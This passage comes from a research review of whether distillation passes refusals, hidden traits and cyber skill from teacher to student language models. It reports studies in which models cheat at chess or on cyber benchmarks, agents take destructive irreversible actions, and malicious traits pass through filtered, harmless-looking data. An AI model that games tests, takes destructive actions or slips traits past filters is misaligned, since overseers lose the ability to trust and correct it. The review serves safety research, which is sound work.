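The teachers refused between 97% and 100% of the harmless instructions, but the students refused at most 4%. The coverage argument explains this well. The students trained only on harmful prompts, so the loss never included the teacher's refusals of harmless ones. If the training set had included harmless prompts, the students would presumably have learned to refuse those too.

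The separation wasn't perfect, as refusals of harmless instructions nearly doubled in both Qwen models, though this was only about 11 to 14 extra refusals per model. The toy example predicts this kind of side effect, because training a model to refuse harmful prompts raises its general tendency to refuse (b) as well as its extra tendency for harmful requests (w). Most of the 805 instructions were plainly innocent, so this test would miss new refusals of legitimate security questions.

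Li and colleagues argue that limiting the loss to 50 tokens protected general skills. When they applied the loss to the whole vocabulary, Llama-3.2-3B's average score on maths and code fell from 44.9 to 41.1. But a bad choice of tokens can make the student much less safe. In one trial, they chose the tokens from the starting model's ordinary answers instead of the teacher's refusals, and the set consisted mostly of line breaks. The success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on Llama-3-8B then rose from 1% to 75%, even though its teacher still refused everything.

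### What made the difference

Some of these studies changed a single condition, such as the teacher or the tokens included in the loss. But the studies differ from one another in many ways, so comparing them can only suggest why some worked better than others.

The form of the refusals is the factor with the most direct support, because the o1-mini experiment compared two sets of answers from the same teacher. In that experiment, plain refusals worked better than long, careful discussions. Yet the examples in *STAR-1* also discuss dangerous requests at length, and they worked very well. They explain which rule applies and why, and a strict filter removed the weak ones. The o1-mini students were trained on careful answers without the reasoning behind them, which may be why Gemma learned to talk about a subject without learning where to stop.

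On-policy training may help because it changes the student less. The models in *SafeSteer* already refused most harmful prompts, so much of their training data was their own refusals. Konig and colleagues found that training models on their own answers hardly affected safety. But on-policy training is neither necessary nor sufficient. Wang and colleagues used a fixed dataset. Li and colleagues tested one rival method that trains on a fixed set of preferences between answers. It cut Llama-3-8B's attack success rate to 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for their own method.

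Pathmanathan and Huang also gave some students a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which Llama Guard 3 rewarded the students' own safe answers. WildJailbreak rates rose in seven of the twelve teacher–student pairs. In the worst case, the rate for the 1B Llama student taught by the 8B teacher rose from 11.0% to 34.1%.

How much a student can gain from safety training depends on how unsafe it is at the start. The three R1 students in the STAR-1 table gave unsafe answers 44% to 64% of the time before the safety training, so even an imperfect teacher could help. Gemma had an attack success rate of 5.0% before it learned from o1-mini. Copying the teacher perfectly would have lowered this by only 2 points, so side effects from the training could easily outweigh the benefit. SafeSteer did improve models that started about as safe as Gemma, but it used much lighter training.

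A student that starts as a raw model can still learn to refuse. All five students in the STAR-1 experiment started as raw models, though they had already learned from R1's answers before they received the safety data. SafeSteer can't work the same way on a raw model, because its teacher depends on refusals the starting model already has.

Teaching a student to refuse can take little compute or data. Training an 8B model on STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight GPUs, and SafeSteer needed only 100 harmful prompts. The repaired DeepSeek students also kept most of their coding skill. A developer who distils a model for code repair could therefore add refusals easily, but someone copying a model to attack computer systems would have no reason to.

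## Experiments on hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

Experiments on subliminal learning show that neutral-looking text can pass on traits of the model that wrote it, so a cautious teacher's code repairs might pass on some of its caution. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Most experiments since have used trivial or harmful traits, so the evidence that refusals pass on this way is much weaker than the evidence for harmful traits.

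### Owls and number sequences

In the best-known experiment, the experimenters give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list, remove the system prompt, and train a student on the remaining lists. Although this training data contains only numbers, the student names owls as its favorite animal more often than before. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two chat models in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. The students' rate of choosing owls rose from 1.1% to an average of 30.7% in Qwen and from 1.0% to 17.8% in Llama.

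The same method can pass on malicious behavior. When Liu and colleagues told the teacher to be malicious instead of telling it to love owls, 29.5% of the Qwen student's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with none before training. The Llama student hardly changed, with 0.6% of its answers misaligned.

Filtering the data for content doesn't reliably stop hidden traits from passing to the student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the training data were faithful paraphrases written by a teacher that favored dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a teacher trained to behave unsafely in a chemistry laboratory. The researchers kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, but the student still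 gave an unsafe answer to a laboratory question.

It isn't clear what carries the signal. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that their order matters. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, a family of small base models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family.

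### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a trait can pass from a teacher to a student that starts with identical weights. If the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, the student's step can't move it away from the trait and will normally move it slightly closer, whatever the prompts.

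The proof is short if the loss is squared error. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights. On the training prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student still has the old weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by JΔ. Gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

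student's step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless JΔ is zero, meaning the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's step reduced the loss for its trait, so a student step partly in the same direction reduces that loss too.

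A toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, shows why the starting point matters. The model's liking for owls is a, and its answer to number prompts is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also changes its number answer to 1. When the student is trained to give the same answer, gradient descent raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each, so the student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls. A student wired differently, so that its liking for owls is a − b, learns the number answer just as well, but its liking for owls stays at 0.

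The theorem covers only a small first step of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee later steps will keep moving the student towards the teacher's trait. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a system prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. The training prompts also have to reveal the change in the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) argues that random noise usually does this, but highly structured inputs can fail to.

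In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first training step, using small image classifiers. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits and had three spare outputs that its training ignored. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

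The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A very small component can therefore have a large effect if it continues throughout training.

### Teachers and students from different families

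Subliminal learning is usually much weaker between unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with the skill of counting letters. They trained a Qwen teacher on this skill and had it answer unrelated instructions. After training on these answers, a student that started from the same Qwen model improved its counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, though it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

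Liu and colleagues tried to make transfer between model families more likely by selecting the number sequences expected to affect each student most. Malicious behavior still did not pass between families. Its rate was 45.2% when both models were Qwen and below 1% in all six pairs from different families.

Transfer can occur without shared starting weights. Tang and colleagues detected it between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data, and between the Pythia and OLMo families. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median increase was 0.8 points. In Pythia, the strongest results between different models often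 came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

The gap between related and unrelated models largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the probabilities include a value for the word "bear" at every position, so the trait isn't entirely hidden. In one pair of different models, removing animal names from the loss stopped almost all transfer.

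Prompts that cover a wide range of subjects may also help a trait pass between model families, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Ordinary distillation data therefore call for some caution, because they are far more varied than lists of numbers.

Many distilled students don't share starting weights with their teacher. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, and an outsider who distils a closed model such as Claude has to start from a different model. The theorem is more relevant to a company that trains one version of its model on the outputs of another.

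### Weakened refusals passed on through harmless answers

Konig and colleagues created weakened teachers by suppressing the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to five different degrees. Each weakened version answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The students started as unaltered copies of the same models and trained only on these answers. Control students, which trained on their own unaltered answers, kept nearly all their refusals.

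The transfer ratio compares the student's rise in attack success rate with the teacher's. It is 0 if nothing passes on and 1 if the student becomes as much less safe as the teacher did. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the calculation is

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 54 / 88 = 0.61

The 60 and 6 are the attack success rates for the students of the weakened and unaltered teachers, and the 92 and 4 are the rates for the teachers themselves. The table leaves out the mildest weakening because it changed the teachers too little for the ratio to be meaningful.

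| Strength of weakening | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | | 1% | 2% | |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Qwen students became less safe with each further weakening of the teacher, while the Llama students hardly changed until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. Konig and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, below which Llama's own safety training resists the signal. Most of the evidence for the threshold comes from one student. If the ratio were constant at 0.25, the student of the 45% teacher should have reached about 13%, but it reached only 5%. The choice of prompts would rarely produce so large a gap by chance,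 but each strength had only one training run, and another run could have given a different result.

The test used 100 prompts, so the true rate for the last Qwen student, measured at 60%, could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 69%. GPT-4.1 judged all the answers, and no human checked its judgments.

A more serious problem is that the experiment has no control teachers altered in random directions, and Konig and colleagues acknowledge that future work should include them. The control students trained on exactly what they would have written themselves, but the other students trained on text from altered models, so some of their loss of safety may be ordinary damage from unfamiliar text. The most weakened Llama teacher also gave garbled answers to 19% of the test prompts, so its training answers may have been unusual too.

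Dubiński and colleagues did include this control in an experiment on cheating. They altered a Qwen teacher so that it cheated at chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the starting model. Students of teachers that were altered in random directions or left unaltered cheated in at most 7.3%. So a hidden signal can pass on a specific bad behavior, but this doesn't prove that such a signal explains the lost refusals.

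Konig's method may also produce stronger transfer than a teacher made permissive by training would. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) finds that teachers altered by adding a vector to their activations pass on biases far more reliably than teachers given a system prompt.

### A destructive habit in an agent

An AI agent can act through tools, so a bad habit can do damage even if nothing the agent writes looks harmful. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing files. The researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion or a destructive tool, then trained a student on the remaining plans. The student started from the same Llama model as the teacher.

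The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that it could delete, archive or flag for review. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the starting model.

An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger effect, 100% against 5%, from a test with only 20 tasks. In the revised version, Dang and colleagues replace that result with smaller effects measured on the larger set of tasks, and withdraw an earlier claim about how the effect varied between settings. The three training runs behind the new average still differed widely, with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

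Part of the effect is unrelated to the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials, compared with 6.9% for a student whose teacher had learned to handle the original 150 tasks with reversible actions. The fine-tuned teachers wrote very short plans, and training on these plans taught students to commit immediately to an action, which was sometimes destructive.

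Dang and colleagues therefore built a second test in which the agent could investigate before acting and its actions took effect. This test no longer makes students look destructive just because they are hasty. The table shows how often the first real action was destructive and how often the agent had irreversibly destroyed something by the end.

| Model | Destructive action first | Something destroyed |
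|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

This is good evidence that the destructive habit itself passed on. The student's default behavior changed more than its willingness to follow a clear rule. When the instructions ruled out destruction, it acted destructively in only 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every setup.

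The filter may have helped to pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the teacher's surviving plans covered a different mix of tasks than the controls' did. Dang and colleagues suggest that this selection could itself give the student information, even though each surviving plan looks safe. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because in larger models the filter removed much less and students still picked up the habit.

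### Political refusals that did not pass on

CTGT, a company that sells AI models to financial firms, studied a more realistic case in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The company used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which avoids or softens many subjects that are sensitive in China, to teach financial reasoning to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It then tested whether the student had also picked up the censorship.

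The test pairs each sensitive question about China with a similar question about another country. One pair covers the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models from different American developers scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Subtracting the second answer's score from the first's separates avoidance of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss difficult ones. The table gives the average gap on 76 pairs about political subjects.

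| Model | Censorship gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b (starting model) | 0.43 |
| Student of DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.39 |
| Same starting model, trained on its own corrected answers | 0.26 |

The three gpt-oss models are practically the same, so no political censorship seems to have passed to the student. The student improved at financial reasoning, and the model trained on its own corrected answers did equally well without DeepSeek's help.

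The result fits both the coverage argument and the theorem. The training data were about finance, so the loss never directly rewarded avoiding political questions, and the two models come from unrelated families. The study is useful because the teacher's refusals came from its developer's training, whereas most subliminal learning experiments use artificial traits. Yu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek's model on their own servers, so an outside filter can't explain the teacher's refusals.

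CTGT has a commercial interest in the finding because it promotes its own distilled models as cheap and suitable for American companies. It says it has released its models, data and tests, but the weights linked at the top of its announcement are only for a smaller, 20-billion-parameter model. The test of that model is weak because fewer than half of the political pairs produced valid scores. The published gaps are also about political subjects, so they don't show what happened to gpt-oss's refusals of harmful requests.

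### Drift along a trait direction

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation of how thousands of weak hints add up to a change in behavior. They measure how strongly each training answer hints at the trait with a preference gap:

G = log P(answer | trait prompt) − average log P(answer | neutral prompts)

P is the probability a model assigns to the answer. G is positive when a list of numbers is more probable under a prompt telling the model to love owls. The teacher generated its lists under that prompt, so G, measured with the teacher, is positive on average, though it can be negative for a particular list. A student that starts from the same model assigns the same probabilities at first and can learn from the same signal.

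Each positive gap tends to push the student's internal state slightly along a trait direction, while the rest of the update moves it more or less at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each example pushes the state that way by 0.001 on average, with random variation of 0.03. The random part is thirty times larger, so the push is almost undetectable in a single example. After 10,000 examples, the steady pushes add up to 10, while the random ones mostly cancel, leaving about 3.

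For single training steps, the correlation between an example's gap and the student's movement was only 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues then trained ten students on data sorted by gap, and over 200 steps the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85.

They also tried to block the movement by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the student moved too far along the trait direction. This reduced the Qwen student's malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and owl preferences from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, preventing the animal preferences lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The method wouldn't block a trait that the developer didn't know to look for.

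A related account, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), holds that the student learns something equivalent to adding one fixed vector to its activations. The researchers saw the effect only with LoRA and optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues have since produced it without either, in a 160-million-parameter model.

A single vector doesn't seem to be enough for every trait. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the vector that most improved letter counting, and it raised accuracy to 48.8%, while their best student reached 59.8% after learning from unrelated text. The vector didn't help with counts higher than those in the teacher's training, but the student got 11.1% of them right.

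Refusals may be well suited to this kind of transfer, since a single direction controls much of a chat model's tendency to refuse. That would help explain Konig's results, where the researchers altered this direction. A cautious teacher might then shift its student along the same direction, but the opposite way.

### Whether caution passes on too

The theorem applies to both good and bad traits. If one copy of a model learns to refuse harmful requests, a second copy trained on the first copy's code repairs should move at least a small step toward refusing them too.

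The closest experimental result comes from another student in Dang and colleagues' study. Its teacher had learned to choose reversible actions, such as archiving a file, on the same 150 tasks. On tasks where deletion was correct, the student chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the starting model. So the student did pick up a cautious habit, and applied it even where it was wrong. But the filter removed only destructive actions, so the training data could still contain reversible ones, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the student may have imitated those.

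A cleaner test would use copies of a model that rarely refuses. The first copy would learn to refuse harmful requests and then write code repairs, with every refusal and warning filtered out. A second copy would train on those repairs, and a third on repairs from an unaltered teacher. If the second copy refused more often than the third, the caution must have passed through the repairs. Konig's models couldn't show such an effect because they already resisted 96% to 99% of the test prompts.

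Caution may be harder to pass on than permissiveness because training on harmless data can weaken a student's refusals. A hidden signal from a permissive teacher would add to that effect, while one from a cautious teacher would have to overcome it. No experiment described here measures whether the cautious teacher's signal or the weakening effect is stronger.

The student also has to learn when to refuse. Dubiński and colleagues tested conditional behavior with a teacher that answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training on the teacher's number sequences, students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teacher, and never on other prompts. They had learned both the behavior and its condition, though much less reliably than the teacher. In Dang's experiments, a teacher that was destructive only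 after a trigger phrase did not pass this behavior on to its students, but that teacher had learned its rule less well than the French-answering one.

### Why transfer is hard to predict

The strength of a trait in the teacher does not reliably predict how much of it the student will acquire. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned it either at the start or at the end. The preference became about equally strong in both groups of teachers, but those trained with the mention at the start passed on much less of it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar when a model with a favorite animal scored a student's own writing and the student trained on the scores. The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 setups by their strict standard. Some scoring models that had learned the same preference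 from different data had no detectable effect.

Results also vary between traits that seem equivalent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested animal preferences in eight new tasks and found some transfer in all of them. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales transferred in nearly 100% of cases and a preference for giraffes in none. Swapping the teacher and student can also change the result. In Tang's experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them.

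Technical choices that have little to do with the trait can matter just as much. Dubiński and colleagues often got stronger transfer by training on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, or by limiting LoRA to one type of layer. The French habit took about 3.4 million training examples to appear with text alone, but only 90,000 with probabilities. In Dang's experiments, removing a single plan from the training data raised one student's rate of destructive choices from 8.8% to 27.8%. A safety test of one student is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both learned from almost the same data.

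## Measurements of how much cyber skill distillation transfers

A student can learn to hack from a stronger model. In two 2025 projects, open models with 32 billion parameters trained on a much larger model's records of hacking exercises and then solved slightly more test exercises than the larger model did. It is less clear how much a student learns about attacks from a teacher's harmless work, such as code repairs. For students of closed models with strong refusals, this is the more important question, because those models supply mostly harmless work.

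### Learning from records of hacking exercises

Capture-the-flag contests are legal security competitions. In each exercise, contestants break into something like a program, a website or an encrypted file to find a short hidden string of text, the flag. Many contestants publish write-ups of their solutions. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open-weight chat model, to turn 6,188 write-ups into training data.

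One copy played the contestant, and the other played the computer by making up plausible output for each command, so no real program ran. The copy playing the computer could see the write-up and the flag, and it could give a hint when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept an attempt only if the contestant found the right flag and the record passed checks on its format and agreement with the write-up. After they removed records that were too long, 9,464 remained.

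*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used working exercises instead of simulated ones. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder attempted 658 of them, with a write-up in the prompt for the 150 exercises that had one. The researchers then removed the write-ups from the records and kept only successful attempts, at most two per exercise, which left 486 records.

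Both projects trained Qwen3 models on their records and tested them on the same 323 exercises, which neither training set included. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | High-school level (91) | University level (192) | Professional level (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, starting model | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Student, 9,464 Cyber-Zero records | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
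| Student, 486 CTF-Dojo records | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (teacher in both projects) | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder (second teacher in CTF-Dojo) | 70.3% | 5.7% | 10.0% | 24.5% |

The starting model solved 71 exercises, the two students solved 108 and 103, and DeepSeek solved 98. The students still trailed DeepSeek on the professional exercises, solving 7 to its 11, but a gap that small could be chance. Smaller students trained on the Cyber-Zero records also improved, the 8B model from 13.3% to 23.2% and the 14B model from 20.1% to 29.1%.

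A student can outperform its teacher here because the training data were better than the teacher's usual work. The teachers could use write-ups of human solutions, and the researchers discarded failed attempts. With write-ups, Qwen3-Coder's success rate on the CTF-Dojo exercises rose from 23.9% to 32.5%. The safety examples in *STAR-1* produced students safer than R1 in much the same way.

Some of the improvement has little to do with hacking. Weak models often fail because they keep repeating the same command. Cyber-Zero training cut the share of attempts with such a loop from 46.4% to 19.2% for the 8B model and from 17.4% to 7.4% for the 32B model. Training on records of other long tasks might have reduced looping too. The main comparisons in both papers are between a student and its own starting model, so they can't separate the teacher's effect from the effects of the human write-ups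 and practice with the tools.

The students also needed a fair amount of data to improve. In the CTF-Dojo experiments, training on 100 records did not raise the 14B model's score (19.8%, against 20.1% before), while the 32B model's score rose almost linearly as the number of records increased to the full 486. Guo and colleagues removed most of a Llama model's refusals with only 100 harmless examples, but their training was much harsher. A student could plausibly lose its refusals well before it gains much skill.

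Neither paper reports refusal rates among its main results. The exercises come from legal contests, so a model has little reason to decline them, and any refusal would be recorded only as a failure. The experiments are also a poor test of whether students inherit a teacher's caution, because the researchers avoided teachers from companies that restrict distillation, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

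### How newer models compare

These scores are low by current standards. The professional exercises come from the Cybench benchmark, on which both 32B students scored 17.5%. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark "saturated". However, cheating can inflate such figures. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cyber tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

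GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tests in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, Infosecurity Magazine reports. By late 2026, the best models could also take control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

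The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. The 2025 students were trained on attempts of at most 40 steps and had the same limit on their own attempts. Their results show that students can learn the skills needed for short exercises from recorded attempts, but they are weak evidence that a small student could learn to carry out a long attack on a defended network.

### What harmless code teaches about attacks

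Suppose a program copies a user's message into a fixed amount of memory without checking how long the message is. Someone who wants to repair it has to do roughly the following:

1. Work out which data a stranger can send to the program.
2. Follow that data through the code to the missing check.
3. Send an overlong message and confirm that the program crashes.
4. Add the check and test again.

An attacker does the first three things too, but then tries to turn the crash into control of the program instead of fixing the flaw. A student that trains on complete records of such repairs therefore practises most of an attack without seeing a harmful request. OpenAI likewise argues that its own models' harmless answers on coding and defensive security could teach a student skills that also serve attackers. These answers can include a lot of searching for flaws, since OpenAI has a tool that scans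 whole codebases, finds previously unknown flaws and proposes patches.

Security repairs leave out exploitation, which can be the hardest part of an attack. ExploitBench measures how far models get in exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The leading US models averaged 76.2% but gained full control in only 20 of the 41 cases, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A student model trained on security repairs should therefore improve more at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

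Ordinary bug fixes overlap less with hacking than security repairs do, since most bugs aren't security flaws and the person fixing one often starts from a report of what went wrong. One test suggests that ordinary fixes teach a student very little about attacks. Zhuo and colleagues gave the 323 exercises to SWE-agent-LM-32B, the coding student of Claude 3.7 Sonnet described earlier. It solved 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size and roughly 40% for Claude. (*Cyber-Zero* calls the comparison model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but *CTF-Dojo* gives the same scores to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which matches the student's starting model.) Training on a strong teacher's bug fixes seems to have made this student worse at hacking exercises.

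Zhuo and colleagues' conclusion that debugging skills don't transfer to cybersecurity goes further than the evidence. A 7B student of the same kind solved no exercises, and they found that it had trouble following basic instructions, which they attributed to overfitting on software engineering tasks. The 32B student could still follow basic instructions, but it may have had a milder version of the same problem and been unable to apply useful knowledge in an unfamiliar setting.

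The comparison is fairer after both models have trained on the Cyber-Zero records, because both are then familiar with the format. After that training, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 26.3% of the exercises and the Qwen2.5 model solved 27.9%, so the earlier training on bug fixes made no visible difference. This is evidence against easy transfer from ordinary bug fixes, but it comes from only one such student, and it is weak evidence about training on repairs of security flaws.

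In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported that training an open model on harmless chemistry answers from a safeguarded model closed about 40% of the open model's skill gap on harmful tasks. Their open models had no refusals to begin with, so the result is only about the transfer of skill.

### Exact reasoning traces and summaries

OpenAI's November 2026 study used harmless data from cybersecurity itself. The teacher did coding and defensive security work, and OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained student on its outputs. One copy learned from what an ordinary user can see (final answers, reasoning summaries, and tool use), and another learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

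Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that after supervised training, the student with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than the student with summaries. OpenAI then gave the students some further reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after this, the student with exact traces led only at the largest inference budget tested (the computing a model uses while it works on a task), and the student with summaries did better at smaller budgets.

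*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning as lightweight and reports that exact traces still gave better results after it. If OKDIARIO's fuller account is right, this was true only at the largest budget. None of the three accounts gives scores or names the benchmarks, so the size of the lead is unknown.

The reversal at smaller budgets may occur because exact traces are long, and a student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. A student trained on summaries may reason more briefly and get further on the same budget. To check this, OpenAI would need to compare how many tokens each student used and how often each ran out.

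According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI thinks the results suggest that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. That is reasonable if attackers can afford large budgets, and they probably can. In the Zero Energy test, a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens but cost $168. For short, cheap tasks, though, the student with summaries did better, which suggests the opposite. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its reasoning hidden, and O'Shei objects that hiding it makes it harder for users to notice when an agent goes wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes outsiders trying to collect the reasoning traces.

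The comparison shows how much exact traces add to the visible outputs, but not how much skill the visible outputs pass on by themselves. Suppose the student with exact traces solves 40% of a benchmark and the one with summaries solves 35%. If the starting model solved 10%, the visible outputs supplied most of the gain, and hiding the traces protects little. If it solved 34%, the visible outputs supplied almost nothing. Neither press account gives the starting model's score. The reinforcement learning could also have raised skill by itself, and neither account mentions a student that had it without distillation.

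Neither account mentions testing for refusals. If the pretrained student was a raw model, it probably had few refusals to lose. A test could still have shown whether it learned any from the teacher's traces.

### Measuring skill and refusals in the same student

The harm a student can do depends on both its skill and its willingness. For a set of harmful cyber requests,

share answered with a working attack = share attempted × share of attempts that work

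The figures below are invented.

| Model | Attempts | Attempts that work | Requests answered with a working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Student that gained only skill | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Student that lost only refusals | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Student with both changes | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The students in the second and third rows are equally dangerous on this measure, but for different reasons, and need different remedies. A developer could repair the third student with some refusal training. The second student refuses as often as it did before distillation, so a test that measured only refusals would not reveal the problem.

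Skill and willingness are easy to confuse, because a model that declines a task also fails it. A student can therefore score higher on a hacking benchmark just because it refuses less. Researchers can avoid this by recording refusals separately from failed attempts, or by testing skill only on exercises that every model in the comparison will attempt.

OpenAI measured compliance with sensitive requests and cyber skill in two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with far more sensitive requests and scored higher on exploit benchmarks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI made this model more permissive on purpose, so the result doesn't show the side effects of distillation.

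British and American government testers examined the cyber skill and safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The Decoder reports that the model helped with offensive cyber work without objecting. The testers tested only the finished model, so their results can't show how its skill or safeguards changed during training.

Zhou and colleagues came closer by comparing both the compliance and the helpfulness of DeepSeek's 70B student with those of its starting model. But a helpfulness score doesn't measure whether an attack works, and the comparison had no control model trained on other data.

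#### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would start with a model that already refuses harmful cyber requests and can solve some hacking exercises. A cautious, more skilled teacher would repair a few thousand security flaws, and the researchers would remove any refusals or warnings from its records. They would then train copies of the starting model on different data:

- the teacher's repairs
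- human-written repairs of the same flaws
- the starting model's own successful repairs
- the teacher's repairs plus a few hundred refusals of harmful cyber requests

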